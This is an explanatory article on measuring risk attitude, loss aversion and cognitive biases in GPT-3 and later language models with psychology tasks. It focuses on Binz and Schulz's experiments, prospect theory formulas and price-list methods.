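# Risk preferences, loss aversion and trust in GPT-3 and later language models, as tested with psychology tasks

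## How a language model takes a psychology test

Psychologists and economists study people's attitude to risk, dislike of losses and trust in strangers by offering them choices about money. A person picks between two gambles, or learns over many rounds which of two slot machines pays better. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to give back. Since 2022 researchers have put the same choices to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model, a series of such experiments and found that its choices resembled people's in some tasks and differed in others. Other researchers have since tested many newer models, and their results often disagree, partly because of the models and partly because of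 how the experimenters ask the questions.

### The program

A language model is a program trained to continue text. Given a text, called the prompt, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers used to compute these probabilities, until the model predicts a very large body of existing text well. An experiment's instructions are also text, so a model that can continue a news article can also continue a page that ends with "I choose option".

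OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, two and a half years before ChatGPT, and it is old and weak by the standards of late 2026. It has 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports training it on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the training mix came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest from a more selective collection of web pages, books and English Wikipedia. GPT-3 had no further training for particular tasks, so the prompt had to contain all the information about a task. The prompt and answer together could take up no more than 2,048 tokens, perhaps 1,500 words.

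In its original form, GPT-3 is a base model, which has only learned to predict text. A base model may continue a question with another question, because lists of questions are common on the web. Companies therefore add post-training to make a base model helpful, safe or better at reasoning. Some post-trained models are conversational models, which answer in dialogue without long intermediate reasoning. Post-training can also affect test results. In a common variant, human raters compare answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) warns that this can teach a model to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Some models agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert".

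A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. This matters a lot for gambles, because the model can calculate which option pays more on average and choose it. Reasoning and conversational models can be trained from the same base model. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, for example, comes in an "Instruct" and a "Think" version, and Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, used such pairs to see what the later training changes. The distinction between the two kinds is not always clear. Ge and colleagues class Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash as conversational, while Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, list it as capable of reasoning and prompt it to reason.

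### One gamble from prompt to result

An experimenter might offer a model a choice between 8 dollars for certain and a 50% chance of winning 20 dollars. The prompt presents this as text, perhaps with a line of introduction, followed by the two labelled options and a question. Binz and Schulz labelled their options F and J. Wang and colleagues used K and U, opened with an invitation to take part in an experiment, and closed with an instruction to return one of the two labels and nothing else.

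The wording around the numbers affects what the test measures. Lin points out that if the prompt is vague, the model may work out averages when the researcher wanted to measure risk aversion, but if the prompt explains the task in detail, the result may show only how well the model follows instructions. Wang and colleagues switched off reasoning in the openly available models and told the others not to calculate expected values, because economists usually want quick, intuitive answers from people. They concede that this may suppress abilities the models have. Ge and colleagues instead kept the instructions minimal and asked for different kinds of answer, from a bare choice to a choice with a short mathematical justification.

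Small changes to the prompt that a person would hardly notice can also change a model's answer. Mainly for this reason, *Machine Psychology* (2023) advises checking every conclusion against altered versions of a test. One routine precaution is to swap the order of the options. If a model picks the sure 8 dollars when that option comes first and the gamble when the gamble comes first, it is favoring the first option, and its answers are very little evidence of its risk preferences.

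The model then continues the text, and the experimenter can measure its choice in two ways. The first is to read the probabilities just before the answer. If the model gives 0.7 to the label of the sure amount and 0.3 to the label of the gamble, those figures are the result, and the prompt only has to be run once. Brown and colleagues scored multiple-choice questions this way, comparing the probability of each possible answer. The second is to run the same prompt many times and count the answers. Wang and colleagues ran each of 35 lotteries 256 times, which makes 8,960 choices for each version of the test. Ge and colleagues ran each prompt 10 times, found that 50 runs changed the results little, and left out runs in which the model named no valid option. Counting is the only method available when a company doesn't release the probabilities. It also suits reasoning models better, because the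 final label depends on the working that comes before it, which differs from run to run.

When researchers count a model's answers over repeated runs, the result depends on temperature, the setting for how random the answers are. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, then at temperature T the program draws it with a probability proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose the sure 8 dollars has a probability of 70% at temperature 1. At 0.7, the setting that Wang and colleagues used, the same model picks it in about 77% of runs. At 0 it picks it practically every time. Two studies that give the same model the same prompt can therefore report different rates of cautious choice only because their temperatures differ. A model that "chose the sure amount" at temperature 0 could have given that answer a probability of 51% or 99% at temperature 1. Binz and Schulz used temperature 0 for most of their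 tasks and 1 where they needed choice probabilities. Lin points out that temperature 0 gives the steadiest scores but may also be the setting least like ordinary use.

### A thousand answers from one model

Repeated runs of the same prompt produce a table that looks like survey results. If a model takes the sure amount in 700 of 1,000 runs, the usual formula gives 70%, plus or minus about 3 percentage points. That margin describes how precisely the experimenter has measured the model's probability of giving that answer to that prompt, whereas in a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people it would describe how close the sample probably comes to the population. Another 9,000 runs would shrink the margin to less than 1 point but would add no information about a reworded prompt or another model.

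Repeated runs of one model share the same parameters and training history, so analysing them as independent participants makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. Lin's *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists this mistake, called pseudoreplication, among the field's statistical errors and recommends counting whatever the experimenter varied independently. A comparison of five models with 20 runs each therefore has five data points, while in a study of wordings on one model, each wording is a data point. Telling the model to play a different character each time does not solve the problem, according to *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024), because all the characters run on the same model. Even separate models are not fully independent of one another.

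Binz and Schulz ask whether a language model counts as one participant or many. GPT-3 is a single model, but it learned to imitate text by a great many people, so its answers might reflect some of their variety. Binz and Schulz leave the question open, but in practice they had to choose a number, and they counted 3,200 runs of one learning task as data from ten participants. The evidence so far does not favour treating one model as many participants. A model's answers often vary less than people's, as Lin notes, so even an exact count of one model's answers across runs may misjudge how much a human group's answers would vary.

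### Famous stories and fresh items

Many classic tests are vignettes, short fixed stories with a question at the end. The best known may be the Linda problem. People read that Linda is outspoken, bright and politically active, then choose whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and an active feminist. The second cannot be more likely than the first, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, yet people tend to choose it. Textbooks and websites have retold the story for decades, usually with the explanation, so a model that gives the right answer or makes the typical human mistake may be repeating text it was trained on.

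Developers have known since GPT-3 was created that a model's training text can contain the tests later used on it. Brown and colleagues tried to remove any overlap between GPT-3's training text and the tests they planned to report, but a fault in their filter left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They searched only for overlap with the benchmarks in their own paper.

The alternative is to have a program generate new items for the task. In a slot-machine task, for example, the program draws new payoffs for every round and writes them into the prompt, so no web page can contain the right choice. Binz and Schulz turned to such tasks after small rewordings of famous vignettes had caused GPT-3 to make bad mistakes. Some generated tasks are only partly new. A program also assembled the text of Binz and Schulz's gambles, but the pairs of problems they used to look for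 human biases came from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose best-known paper on the subject dates from 1979. Ge and colleagues wrote gambles that resemble the classic ones without copying them. This lowers the risk of recall but probably does not eliminate it, since, according to Lin, close paraphrases and even a familiar test format may trigger it.

### Expected value, risk attitude and certainty equivalent

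The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of 20 dollars, with nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 dollars. Someone who chooses a guaranteed 8 dollars over this gamble gives up 2 dollars on average, and counts as risk-averse.

The opposite choice is less informative, because someone who takes the gamble over 8 dollars might value it at 8.50, 10 or 15 dollars, and at 8.50 would still be mildly risk-averse. Researchers therefore look for the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a chooser finds exactly as good as the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, derived it from choices instead of asking people to name a figure. A computer showed a gamble beside seven sure amounts, and the participant chose between the gamble and each amount. The participant then did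 the same with seven more closely spaced amounts around the point where they had switched. The certainty equivalent was the midpoint between the lowest amount accepted and the highest refused. If someone accepts 8 dollars in place of the gamble but refuses 7, the estimate is 7.50.

A chooser is risk-averse if the certainty equivalent is below the expected value, risk-neutral if the two are equal, and risk-seeking if the certainty equivalent is higher. The same rule applies to losses. A 50% chance of losing 20 dollars has an expected value of −10 dollars, so someone who would rather pay 12 dollars for certain than face it is risk-averse.

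These terms all describe patterns of choice, which do not by themselves show an inner preference, especially in a program that learned from people's writing. According to Lin, a model that consistently scores as risk-averse may be reproducing what is typical of its training text. Repeating the test would not reveal this, because the bias would push every score the same way.

### The formulas of prospect theory

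If people cared only about expected value, they would take the 50% chance of 20 dollars over a sure 8, and many do not. Economists long explained such choices with expected utility theory, in which a person adds up the usefulness of each outcome, weighted by its probability. Kahneman and Tversky found too many choices that this theory could not accommodate, and proposed prospect theory. In their account people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and they do not take probabilities at face value. Two functions express this. The first turns an amount of money x into a subjective value:

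v(x) = x^a for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −lambda × (−x)^a for losses (x < 0)

An exponent a below 1 means that each further dollar adds a little less than the one before. Lambda measures loss aversion, that is, how much more a loss weighs than an equal gain; at lambda = 1 they weigh the same. The second function turns a probability p into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. The total value of a gamble with one possible prize is the prize's subjective value times the weight given to its probability.

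Tversky and Kahneman fitted these functions to the choices of 25 graduate students. The median exponent was 0.88 and the median lambda was 2.25, though later researchers dispute the lambda figure. The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With a γ of 0.61, a 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 13%, and a 95% chance gets a weight of about 79%.

The gamble for 20 dollars shows how the value function and the probability weighting combine. The prize has a subjective value of 20^0.88, or about 14.0. Multiplied by the plain probability of 0.5, that comes to 7.0, which is as good as a sure 9.10 dollars, so the chooser would still gamble rather than take a sure 8 dollars. But a 50% chance has a weight of only about 0.42. With that weight, the gamble's value drops to 5.9, its certainty equivalent falls to about 7.50 dollars, and the chooser takes the sure 8 dollars. Most of the caution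 in this example comes from the probability weighting, and a researcher who fitted only the value function would wrongly attribute it to the value function.

Loss aversion affects choices when a gamble can either win or lose money, such as a coin flip to win or lose 100 dollars. Ignoring probability weighting, the win has a subjective value of 100^0.88, or about 57.5, and the loss has a value of −2.25 × 57.5, or about −129.5. The average is about −36. Declining has a value of zero, so the chooser refuses the flip. The possible win would have to rise to about 251 dollars before the flip became acceptable.

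To apply the theory to a language model, researchers infer the theory's parameters from the model's choices. Wang and colleagues assume that the more one option's value exceeds the other's, the more often the model will pick it. They then use a program to find the exponent, lambda and γ that best reproduce the observed shares of choices. The program would return numbers even for haphazard choices, so they also check how well the theory fits before interpreting the numbers. A model that maximised expected value would have a value of 1 for all three. For that model, the coin flip is worth zero, the same as declining it.

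## GPT-3 on gambles, bandit tasks and reworded puzzles

Binz and Schulz scored GPT-3's choices between gambles by how much expected value it gave up, then compared its answers to pairs of related problems to look for human biases. They did not fit the parameters of prospect theory to its choices. In other experiments, GPT-3 had to learn the value of two options from experience, solve short puzzles and reason about causes. The journal PNAS published the article in February 2023. A preprint from June 2022 includes the puzzles and the paired gambles with GPT-3's responses, so readers can check much of the analysis.

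### More than 13,000 gambles

The gambles came from an existing collection already tested on people. Each problem described two options by their amounts and probabilities. Choices were scored by regret, the expected value of the better option minus that of the chosen one. Someone who takes a sure 8 dollars over a 50% chance of 20 dollars has a regret of 2 dollars, and so does someone who takes that gamble over a sure 12 dollars. Regret therefore measures how much money a chooser gives up on average, but not whether the chooser was too cautious or not cautious enough.

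OpenAI offered GPT-3 in four sizes at the time, and only the largest, Davinci, did better than random choice. People did better still, even though many people give up some expected value to avoid risk. Binz and Schulz used Davinci for the rest of their experiments.

To see how much the wording mattered, Binz and Schulz tested 12 versions of the prompt on 2,500 of the gambles. Each version contained either a question about which option GPT-3 preferred or a request to select one. The amounts were in dollars, euros or generic coins, and the option labels were F and J or 1 and 2. With ten of the versions, GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people. The other two combined a request, the labels F and J, and amounts in dollars or euros. With these, its regret did not differ significantly from that of random choice, though a larger sample might have shown a difference. The one in dollars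 differed from the original prompt only in using a request instead of a question. GPT-3 did better with questions than requests overall, which Binz and Schulz attributed to the question being less ambiguous.

### Six biases in pairs of problems

Kahneman and Tversky found biases by giving people two related choices and comparing the answers. Binz and Schulz gave 17 problems based on theirs to GPT-3 and compared its answers in 13 pairs. Option F was always the riskier one.

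In one of these problems, GPT-3 receives 1,000 dollars and chooses between a sure 500 more and a 50% chance of 1,000 more. In another, it receives 2,000 dollars and chooses between losing 500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. Both problems offer a choice between ending with 1,500 dollars for certain and an even chance of ending with 1,000 or 2,000. GPT-3 gave the gamble option a probability of 52% in the gain version and 62% in the loss version.

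Binz and Schulz expressed such differences as a log-odds ratio. The odds of a choice are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, and the log-odds ratio for two problems is

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of choosing option F. They arranged each pair so that a positive number means a shift in the same direction as people's. In the example, the odds are 0.617/0.383 = 1.61 with losses and 0.515/0.485 = 1.06 with gains, so the log-odds ratio is 0.47 − 0.06 = 0.41. The subtraction removes any constant pull toward the letter F, because such a pull adds the same amount to both terms. Temperature changes the size of the result but not its sign, since a temperature of T divides both terms by T.

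The table gives examples of all six biases, with log-odds ratios derived from the probabilities in the preprint. The preprint does not label the pairs by bias, so the grouping here is based on the order of its list and on how Kahneman and Tversky used the problems.

| Bias | What people tend to do | The two problems | GPT-3's probability of the riskier option | Log-odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
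| Framing effect | Take more risk when the same outcomes appear as losses | The 500-dollar choice above, as a gain and as a loss | 52%, 62% | +0.41 |
| Certainty effect | Give extra weight to a guaranteed outcome | 33% chance of $2,500 and 66% chance of $2,400, or a sure $2,400; 33% chance of $2,500, or 34% chance of $2,400 | 20%, 39% | +0.89 |
| Overweighting | Treat small probabilities differently from large ones | 45% chance of $6,000, or 90% chance of $3,000; 0.1% chance of $6,000, or 0.2% chance of $3,000 | 6%, 49% | +2.73 |
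| Reflection effect, high probability | Avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses | 80% chance of $4,000, or a sure $3,000, as a gain and as a loss | 28%, 69% | +1.75 |
| Reflection effect, tiny probability | Seek risk with gains and avoid it with losses | 0.1% chance of $5,000, or a sure $5, as a gain and as a loss | 10%, 83% | −3.81 |
| Isolation effect | Ignore a stage that all options share | 20% chance of $4,000, or 25% chance of $3,000, in one stage and in two | 22%, 67% | −1.94 |
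| Magnitude perception | Weigh a difference between small amounts more than the same difference between large ones | 25% chance of $6,000, or 25% chances of $4,000 and of $2,000, as a gain and as a loss | 21%, 20% | −0.06 |

By Binz and Schulz's count, GPT-3 showed the framing effect, the certainty effect and overweighting, but not the other three.

The evidence for the certainty effect is mixed. In the example from the table, removing a 66% chance of 2,400 dollars from both options turns one problem into the other. Under expected utility theory this should make no difference, but GPT-3, like people, gambled more once the sure amount was gone. Its choices also shifted in the same direction as people's in a pair of problems with losses. In another classic pair, the choice between an 80% chance of 4,000 dollars and a sure 3,000 becomes a choice between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance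 of 3,000. People tend to switch to the 4,000-dollar option, but GPT-3's probability of choosing it fell slightly, from 28% to 22%.

Overweighting produced a much larger shift. GPT-3 nearly always took a 90% chance of 3,000 dollars over a 45% chance of 6,000, but was almost exactly indifferent when the chances were 0.2% and 0.1%. However, these problems fit the article's definition of overweighting only loosely. The definition concerns equal differences in probability, such as 1% against 2% and 41% against 42%, whereas the differences in these gambles are 45 and 0.1 percentage points.

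GPT-3 can score negative for a bias and still answer inconsistently. The isolation effect is tested with a two-stage game that has a 75% chance of ending with nothing and a 25% chance of leading to a choice between a sure 3,000 dollars and an 80% chance of 4,000. Over the whole game, this is the same as choosing between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. People tend to forget the first stage and take the "sure" 3,000. GPT-3 chose the riskier option 22% of the time in the single-stage version and 67% of the time in the two-stage version. The test counts this as no isolation effect because the shift is in the opposite direction to people's.

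The test of magnitude perception may have failed. In the preprint's version of the loss problem, the word "losing" is missing before one of the amounts, so the safer option seems to include a 25% chance of winning $2,000. That alone could explain why GPT-3 preferred it. The preprint's list also pairs this problem with an unrelated gamble, probably by mistake. With that pairing, the log-odds ratio would be +0.87 and GPT-3 would show the bias, contrary to what the article reports.

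### The direction of the reflection effect

The article's main text defines the reflection effect as seeking risk with gains and avoiding it with losses. Kahneman and Tversky mainly found the reverse. When the probabilities are substantial, people avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. The pattern flips when the probabilities are tiny, which helps explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. The preprint's pairs follow Kahneman and Tversky. At high probabilities the log-odds ratio is positive if GPT-3 takes more risk with losses, and at low probabilities it is positive if GPT-3 takes more risk with gains. The mistake is therefore in the article's wording and does not seem to have affected the analysis.

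GPT-3's score was positive on three of the five reflection pairs. In four pairs, it took the riskier option more often with losses than with gains, mostly regardless of probability, and this simpler pattern fits its answers better. Its choices resembled people's when a large loss was likely, but it also preferred a 0.1% chance of losing $5,000 to a sure loss of $5, which amounts to turning down fairly priced insurance.

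"Three biases out of six" is a rough summary. Two positive pairs out of three counted as a certainty effect, but three out of five did not count as a reflection effect, and the main text gives no rule for combining pairs. Each figure also comes from a single wording, because the 12 prompt variants tested only regret. The count may not hold for other models either. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* gave seven later models problems from Kahneman, Tversky and others, and found that their responses to the same prompts varied extensively. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) used 220 scenarios written by psychologists and found behaviour consistent with human biases in 17.8% to 57.3% of situations.

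None of these tests measures loss aversion, and the article's main text contains no estimate of lambda. Lambda could not have been estimated from the paired problems, because none combines a possible win and a possible loss in the same gamble. When every outcome is a loss, lambda multiplies the value of both options and does not change which is higher. The study did not measure trust either. GPT-3 never had a partner who could keep or return its money, and the preprint lists economic games among the topics for future work.

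### Learning from payoffs in the horizon task

GPT-3 could read every probability in the gambles, but in the horizon task it had to judge two options by what they had paid so far. The task is a two-armed bandit, in which both options pay varying amounts and each choice reveals only the payoff of the option chosen. The experimenter dictates the first four choices in every game. The player then makes either one or six free choices, and knows this number, called the horizon, in advance.

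The dictated choices control what the player knows about each option. In some games they reveal two payoffs from each, and in others three from one and only one from the other. Trying the less familiar option can make sense when six choices remain, because the player can keep choosing it if it turns out to be better, but this benefit disappears when only one choice remains. People do try the less familiar option more often in longer games, which is called directed exploration. They also choose more erratically in these games, which is called random exploration and can also uncover a better option.

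Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3's regret averaged 2.72 per choice, compared with 3.24 for people. This gap is small relative to the variation between choices, which had a standard deviation of about 6 for GPT-3 and 10 for people. The significance test treated every choice as a separate observation, although each person made many, so it probably overstates how certain the difference is.

GPT-3 did no better than people in games with one free choice. In the longer games, it began with lower regret, but people improved more, and by the last choice their regret was about equal. This is what one would expect if people used their early choices to explore and GPT-3 did not.

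To test for exploration directly, Binz and Schulz analysed the first free choice of each game with a logistic regression, which treats the log-odds of a choice as a weighted sum:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁d + w₂h + w₃dh + b

In games with unequal information, p is the probability of choosing the less familiar option and d is its lead in average payoff so far. The variable h is 1 in long games and 0 in short ones, and b captures any constant bias. Directed exploration would make w₂ positive, because it raises the chance of choosing the less familiar option in long games. For GPT-3, w₂ was −0.15 ± 0.27, so the model showed no sign of directed exploration.

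A second regression modelled p, the probability of choosing option J, in the games with equal information. If GPT-3 explored more randomly in long games, payoffs would affect its choices less in those games and w₃ would be negative. The estimate was −0.02, too close to zero to show such an effect. The payoff weight w₁ was 0.18, so each extra point in an option's average payoff raised the odds of choosing it by about 20%. Binz and Schulz interpret this as a rudimentary form of random exploration. A chooser who always tries to pick the better option but sometimes makes mistakes would produce the same figure, so the evidence for any exploration is weak.

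GPT-3 also had a strong tendency to choose whichever option had appeared more often in the prompt, even with no reason to do so. Binz and Schulz attribute part of this to its training on ordinary text, where a phrase that has just appeared several times, like "Option F" in the prompt, is likely to appear again.

### From a casino to an investment fund

The original prompt for the horizon task was set in a casino. Binz and Schulz wrote another about investing in funds, then varied the currency and the labels to make 12 versions. GPT-3 did better than chance in every version and better than people in 11. It also explored in mostly the same way, except in the three investment versions with the labels F and J, where its preference for the more familiar option grew significantly. Binz and Schulz describe this as risk-averse behaviour.

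They suggest that the high stakes of a financial setting encourage caution, which would mean GPT-3 adapted sensibly to its surroundings. The evidence for this is thin in GPT-3's case, though the explanation would be natural for a person who plays slot machines for fun and invests pension savings with care. The article reports the effect only for prompts with the labels F and J, and it is hard to see why calling the funds 1 and 2 would lower the stakes. GPT-3's habit of repeating a frequent phrase could also interact with the new wording in ways unrelated to caution.

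Avoiding the less familiar fund also differs from risk aversion as measured with the gambles. Someone who turns down a 50% chance of 20 dollars knows the odds. Players in the horizon task aren't told the odds, so those who stay with the familiar fund may be doing so because they know too little about the other one. A direct test of the high-stakes explanation would keep the story the same and change the amounts, as later researchers have done with newer models.

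### One participant or many

The effect of the investment story led Binz and Schulz to ask whether GPT-3 should count as one participant or many. If it is one participant, the change of story altered that participant's behaviour. If it stands for many, the casino prompt may have brought out the way gamblers write and the investment prompt the way cautious savers write, without any single participant becoming more careful.

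Their data cannot settle this, since the ten "participants" in the horizon task differed only in the payoffs the program happened to draw. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) observes that models sometimes give answers like those of the average human participant. A match with the average fits either view, because an average does not measure how much people differ from one another.

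Binz and colleagues later trained Meta's LLaMA model by rewarding it for responding as human volunteers had in psychology experiments. The New York Times (2025) reports that the resulting model, Centaur, could use some of a volunteer's answers to predict the rest. GPT-3 had no such training, and Binz and Schulz did not ask it to imitate anyone in particular.

Even treating a model as one participant has limits, because companies change their models. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, a study of GPT-3.5, warns that its results may not apply to other models or even other versions of the same one. It cites evidence that ChatGPT's political leanings, as measured by survey questions, varied over time. It is therefore safest to apply a result like the one for the investment fund only to the model version and family of prompts tested.

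### Twelve puzzles and their altered versions

Binz and Schulz also gave GPT-3 12 vignettes from the psychology literature. It got six right and made common human mistakes on the other six. In the Linda problem, it judged Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. It also failed all three items of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have intuitive but wrong answers. In one item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but GPT-3 gave the intuitive answer of 10 cents.

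GPT-3's successes included the cab problem. In a city where 15% of cabs are blue and 85% are green, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. People often rely on the witness and neglect how rare blue cabs are. The probability that the cab was blue is (0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2), or about 0.41, and GPT-3 answered 0.4. It also solved the psychologist Peter Wason's card puzzle. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one face has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, though most people say A and 4. Only an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule.

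Binz and Schulz classed all 12 answers as human-like, but their criterion was generous. They accepted typical human mistakes and also correct answers, even on problems that most people get wrong, such as the card puzzle.

Small changes to the vignettes produced answers that few people would give. When the cards appeared in the order 4, 7, A, K, GPT-3 chose A and K. In both orders it chose the A and the last card, so it may never have applied the rule, though two answers are too few to be sure. The cab prompt mentioned only blue and green cabs, but GPT-3 gave a 20% probability that the cab in the accident was black. When the bat cost a dollar more "than the bat", which is impossible, it still answered that the ball cost 10 cents. In a puzzle about a box that makes a sound when certain objects touch it, GPT-3 answered that a green object alone would set it off, then accepted the opposite assumption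 in a follow-up question.

These failures suggest that some of GPT-3's original answers came from familiar text. Binz raises this possibility for the Linda problem in a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, *GPT-3's Artificial Intelligence from a Psychologist's Point of View* (2023). GPT-3's answer to the preprint's card puzzle also hints at this. The puzzle wrongly describes the cards as having a number on one side and a coloured patch on the other, but GPT-3 gave the textbook answer for cards with letters and numbers.

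Recall of the exact text cannot explain all the results, however. *Do Large Language Models reason like us?* tested a series of OpenAI models on new versions of the Linda problem and the Cognitive Reflection Test. The oldest models produced no sensible answers, while somewhat later ones often made the same intuitive errors as people. According to the survey *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), ChatGPT and GPT-4 no longer made GPT-3's mistakes on such tests.

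GPT-3's results on two generated tasks differed from its results on the vignettes. In a game about spaceships and treasure, Binz and Schulz found that its choices depended on whether a reward had followed a common or a rare event. This is a sign of planning, which its quick answers to the bat-and-ball problem would not have suggested. GPT-3 also failed a generated causal task, although it had solved all three causal vignettes. It made the same predictions whether substance A caused B or B caused A.

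### Published responses

Shiffrin and Mitchell (2023), in *Probing the psychology of AI models*, welcome the use of psychology experiments to study AI models. They point out that ordinary benchmarks can contain accidental patterns that let a program find the right answer for the wrong reason, and that a human-level score on such a test has rarely meant human-level ability more broadly. They mainly criticize Binz and Schulz for not using their results to explain why GPT-3 succeeded on some tasks and failed on others. They find this understandable, since psychologists have studied people in this way for more than a century and still have a long way to go.

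Shiffrin and Mitchell also consider whether GPT-3 and people might reach the same answers by similar means. Both draw on a vast number of past examples and may exploit the correlations among them. But someone with enough time and motivation can work through the card puzzle step by step, imagining what each card might reveal and keeping the results in working memory. GPT-3 has no working memory, so they think it unlikely that it reasons in this explicit way. This objection applies less to today's reasoning models.

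Stella, Hills and Kenett responded in an October 2023 letter to PNAS, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models needs to extend beyond human biases*. They credit Binz and Schulz with encouraging the use of psychological methods on language models. They also stress the problem of human-made content in the training text, which Binz and Schulz had acknowledged. As their title indicates, they want psychologists to look for more than human biases.

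In *PhDGPT*, a later paper on GPT-3.5, Stella and colleagues (De Duro, Improta et al., 2024) argue that models can have biases that people lack, because they acquire knowledge differently. Their two examples are hallucination, which they define as text unrelated to the prompt, and "myopic overconfidence", in which a model takes an absolute position without clear reasoning. GPT-3's estimate for the black cab is at least close to myopic overconfidence, since it gave a definite number for something the prompt gave it no way to estimate. Tests for the six Kahneman and Tversky biases would not have revealed this fault.

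*Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) makes the related argument that the study of language models should start from the problem they learn to solve, which is to predict the next word of internet text. This approach is useful for the horizon task. Anyone who knew how GPT-3 was trained could have predicted, without mentioning risk, that it would tend to repeat a frequent option, which a psychologist might call caution. The PubMed record of Stella and colleagues' letter lists no reply from Binz and Schulz.

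## Risk attitude: how it is measured and what models choose

Binz and Schulz's regret score could not distinguish a chooser who was too cautious from one who was too bold. Economists distinguish the two by looking at how choices change as a gamble becomes more attractive. They may offer a list of choices whose terms change row by row, have people split a budget between two uncertain assets, or let a prize grow along with the risk of losing it. Researchers have tried all three methods on language models, and a model that looks risk-neutral on one can look extremely cautious on another.

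### Price lists

A price list repeats a choice between two options, changing the terms slightly in each row. The row where the chooser changes from one option to the other is the switching point. Tversky and Kahneman's comparison of a gamble with a series of sure amounts is one example. The economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury published the best-known list in 2002. Every row has a safer gamble that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both gambles, starting at 10% in the first row and rising by 10 percentage points per row to 100%. A risk-neutral chooser takes the safer gamble in the first four rows and switches in row 5, where the riskier gamble first has the higher expected value. A risk-averse chooser switches later.

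Economists often convert the switching point into a coefficient of constant relative risk aversion, r. They assume that an amount x has the utility

u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

or ln x when r = 1, and that the chooser takes the gamble with the higher expected utility. An r of 0 means risk-neutral, a positive r risk-averse and a negative r risk-seeking. "Constant relative" means that multiplying every amount by 100 would not change any choice.

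An r of 0.5, which makes the utility of x equal to 2√x, would explain a switch in row 7. In row 6, the cautious gamble has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2√2.00 + 0.4 × 2√1.60 = 2.71, and the bold gamble has 2.61. In row 7 the figures are 2.74 and 2.94, so the person switches to the bold gamble. Any r between 0.41 and 0.68 would produce the same switch, as the table shows.

| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Expected value of the cautious gamble | Expected value of the bold gamble | r at which the two are equally good |
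|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | −0.14 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | 1.37 |

*Price risk aversion vs payoff risk aversion* (2025), a laboratory study of people, favours such lists because they are simple and because a single switching point is easy to convert into r. The conversion assumes that the chooser follows expected utility theory and switches only once.

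### Dislike of risk and the value of extra money

A positive r indicates that someone is cautious, but not why. A person may take a sure $8 over a 50% chance of $20 because the first $8 matters more to them than the next $12, or because they dislike not knowing what they will get. The formula for r can only represent the first reason, since the value of money is the only thing in it that can vary, so all caution is counted as that kind.

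Converting a certainty equivalent to r can be misleading. In the earlier prospect theory example, most of the caution about this gamble came from probability weighting. Its certainty equivalent of $7.50 converts to an r of about 0.3, but the value function alone corresponds to an r of 0.12.

The problem is harder with language models, which have nothing to spend the money on. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, acknowledge that their price lists do not separate a model's attitude to risk from the value it places on more of a good. They argue, however, that a model is very probably risk-neutral if it maximises the expected number of dollars and there is no reason to think that each extra dollar is worth more than the last.

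Separating the two causes of caution requires a second measurement. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which models rate how receiving a single sum would feel, from −50 to +50, and separately choose between gambles and sure amounts within the same range of sums. Suppose a model chooses a sure $8 over a 50% chance of $20, and rates $0 at 0, $8 at 30 and $20 at 50. The gamble's average rating is 25, below the 30 for $8, so the falling value of each extra dollar is enough to explain the choice. If the model had rated $8 at only 20, the same choice would suggest a dislike of risk or a low weight on the 50% chance.

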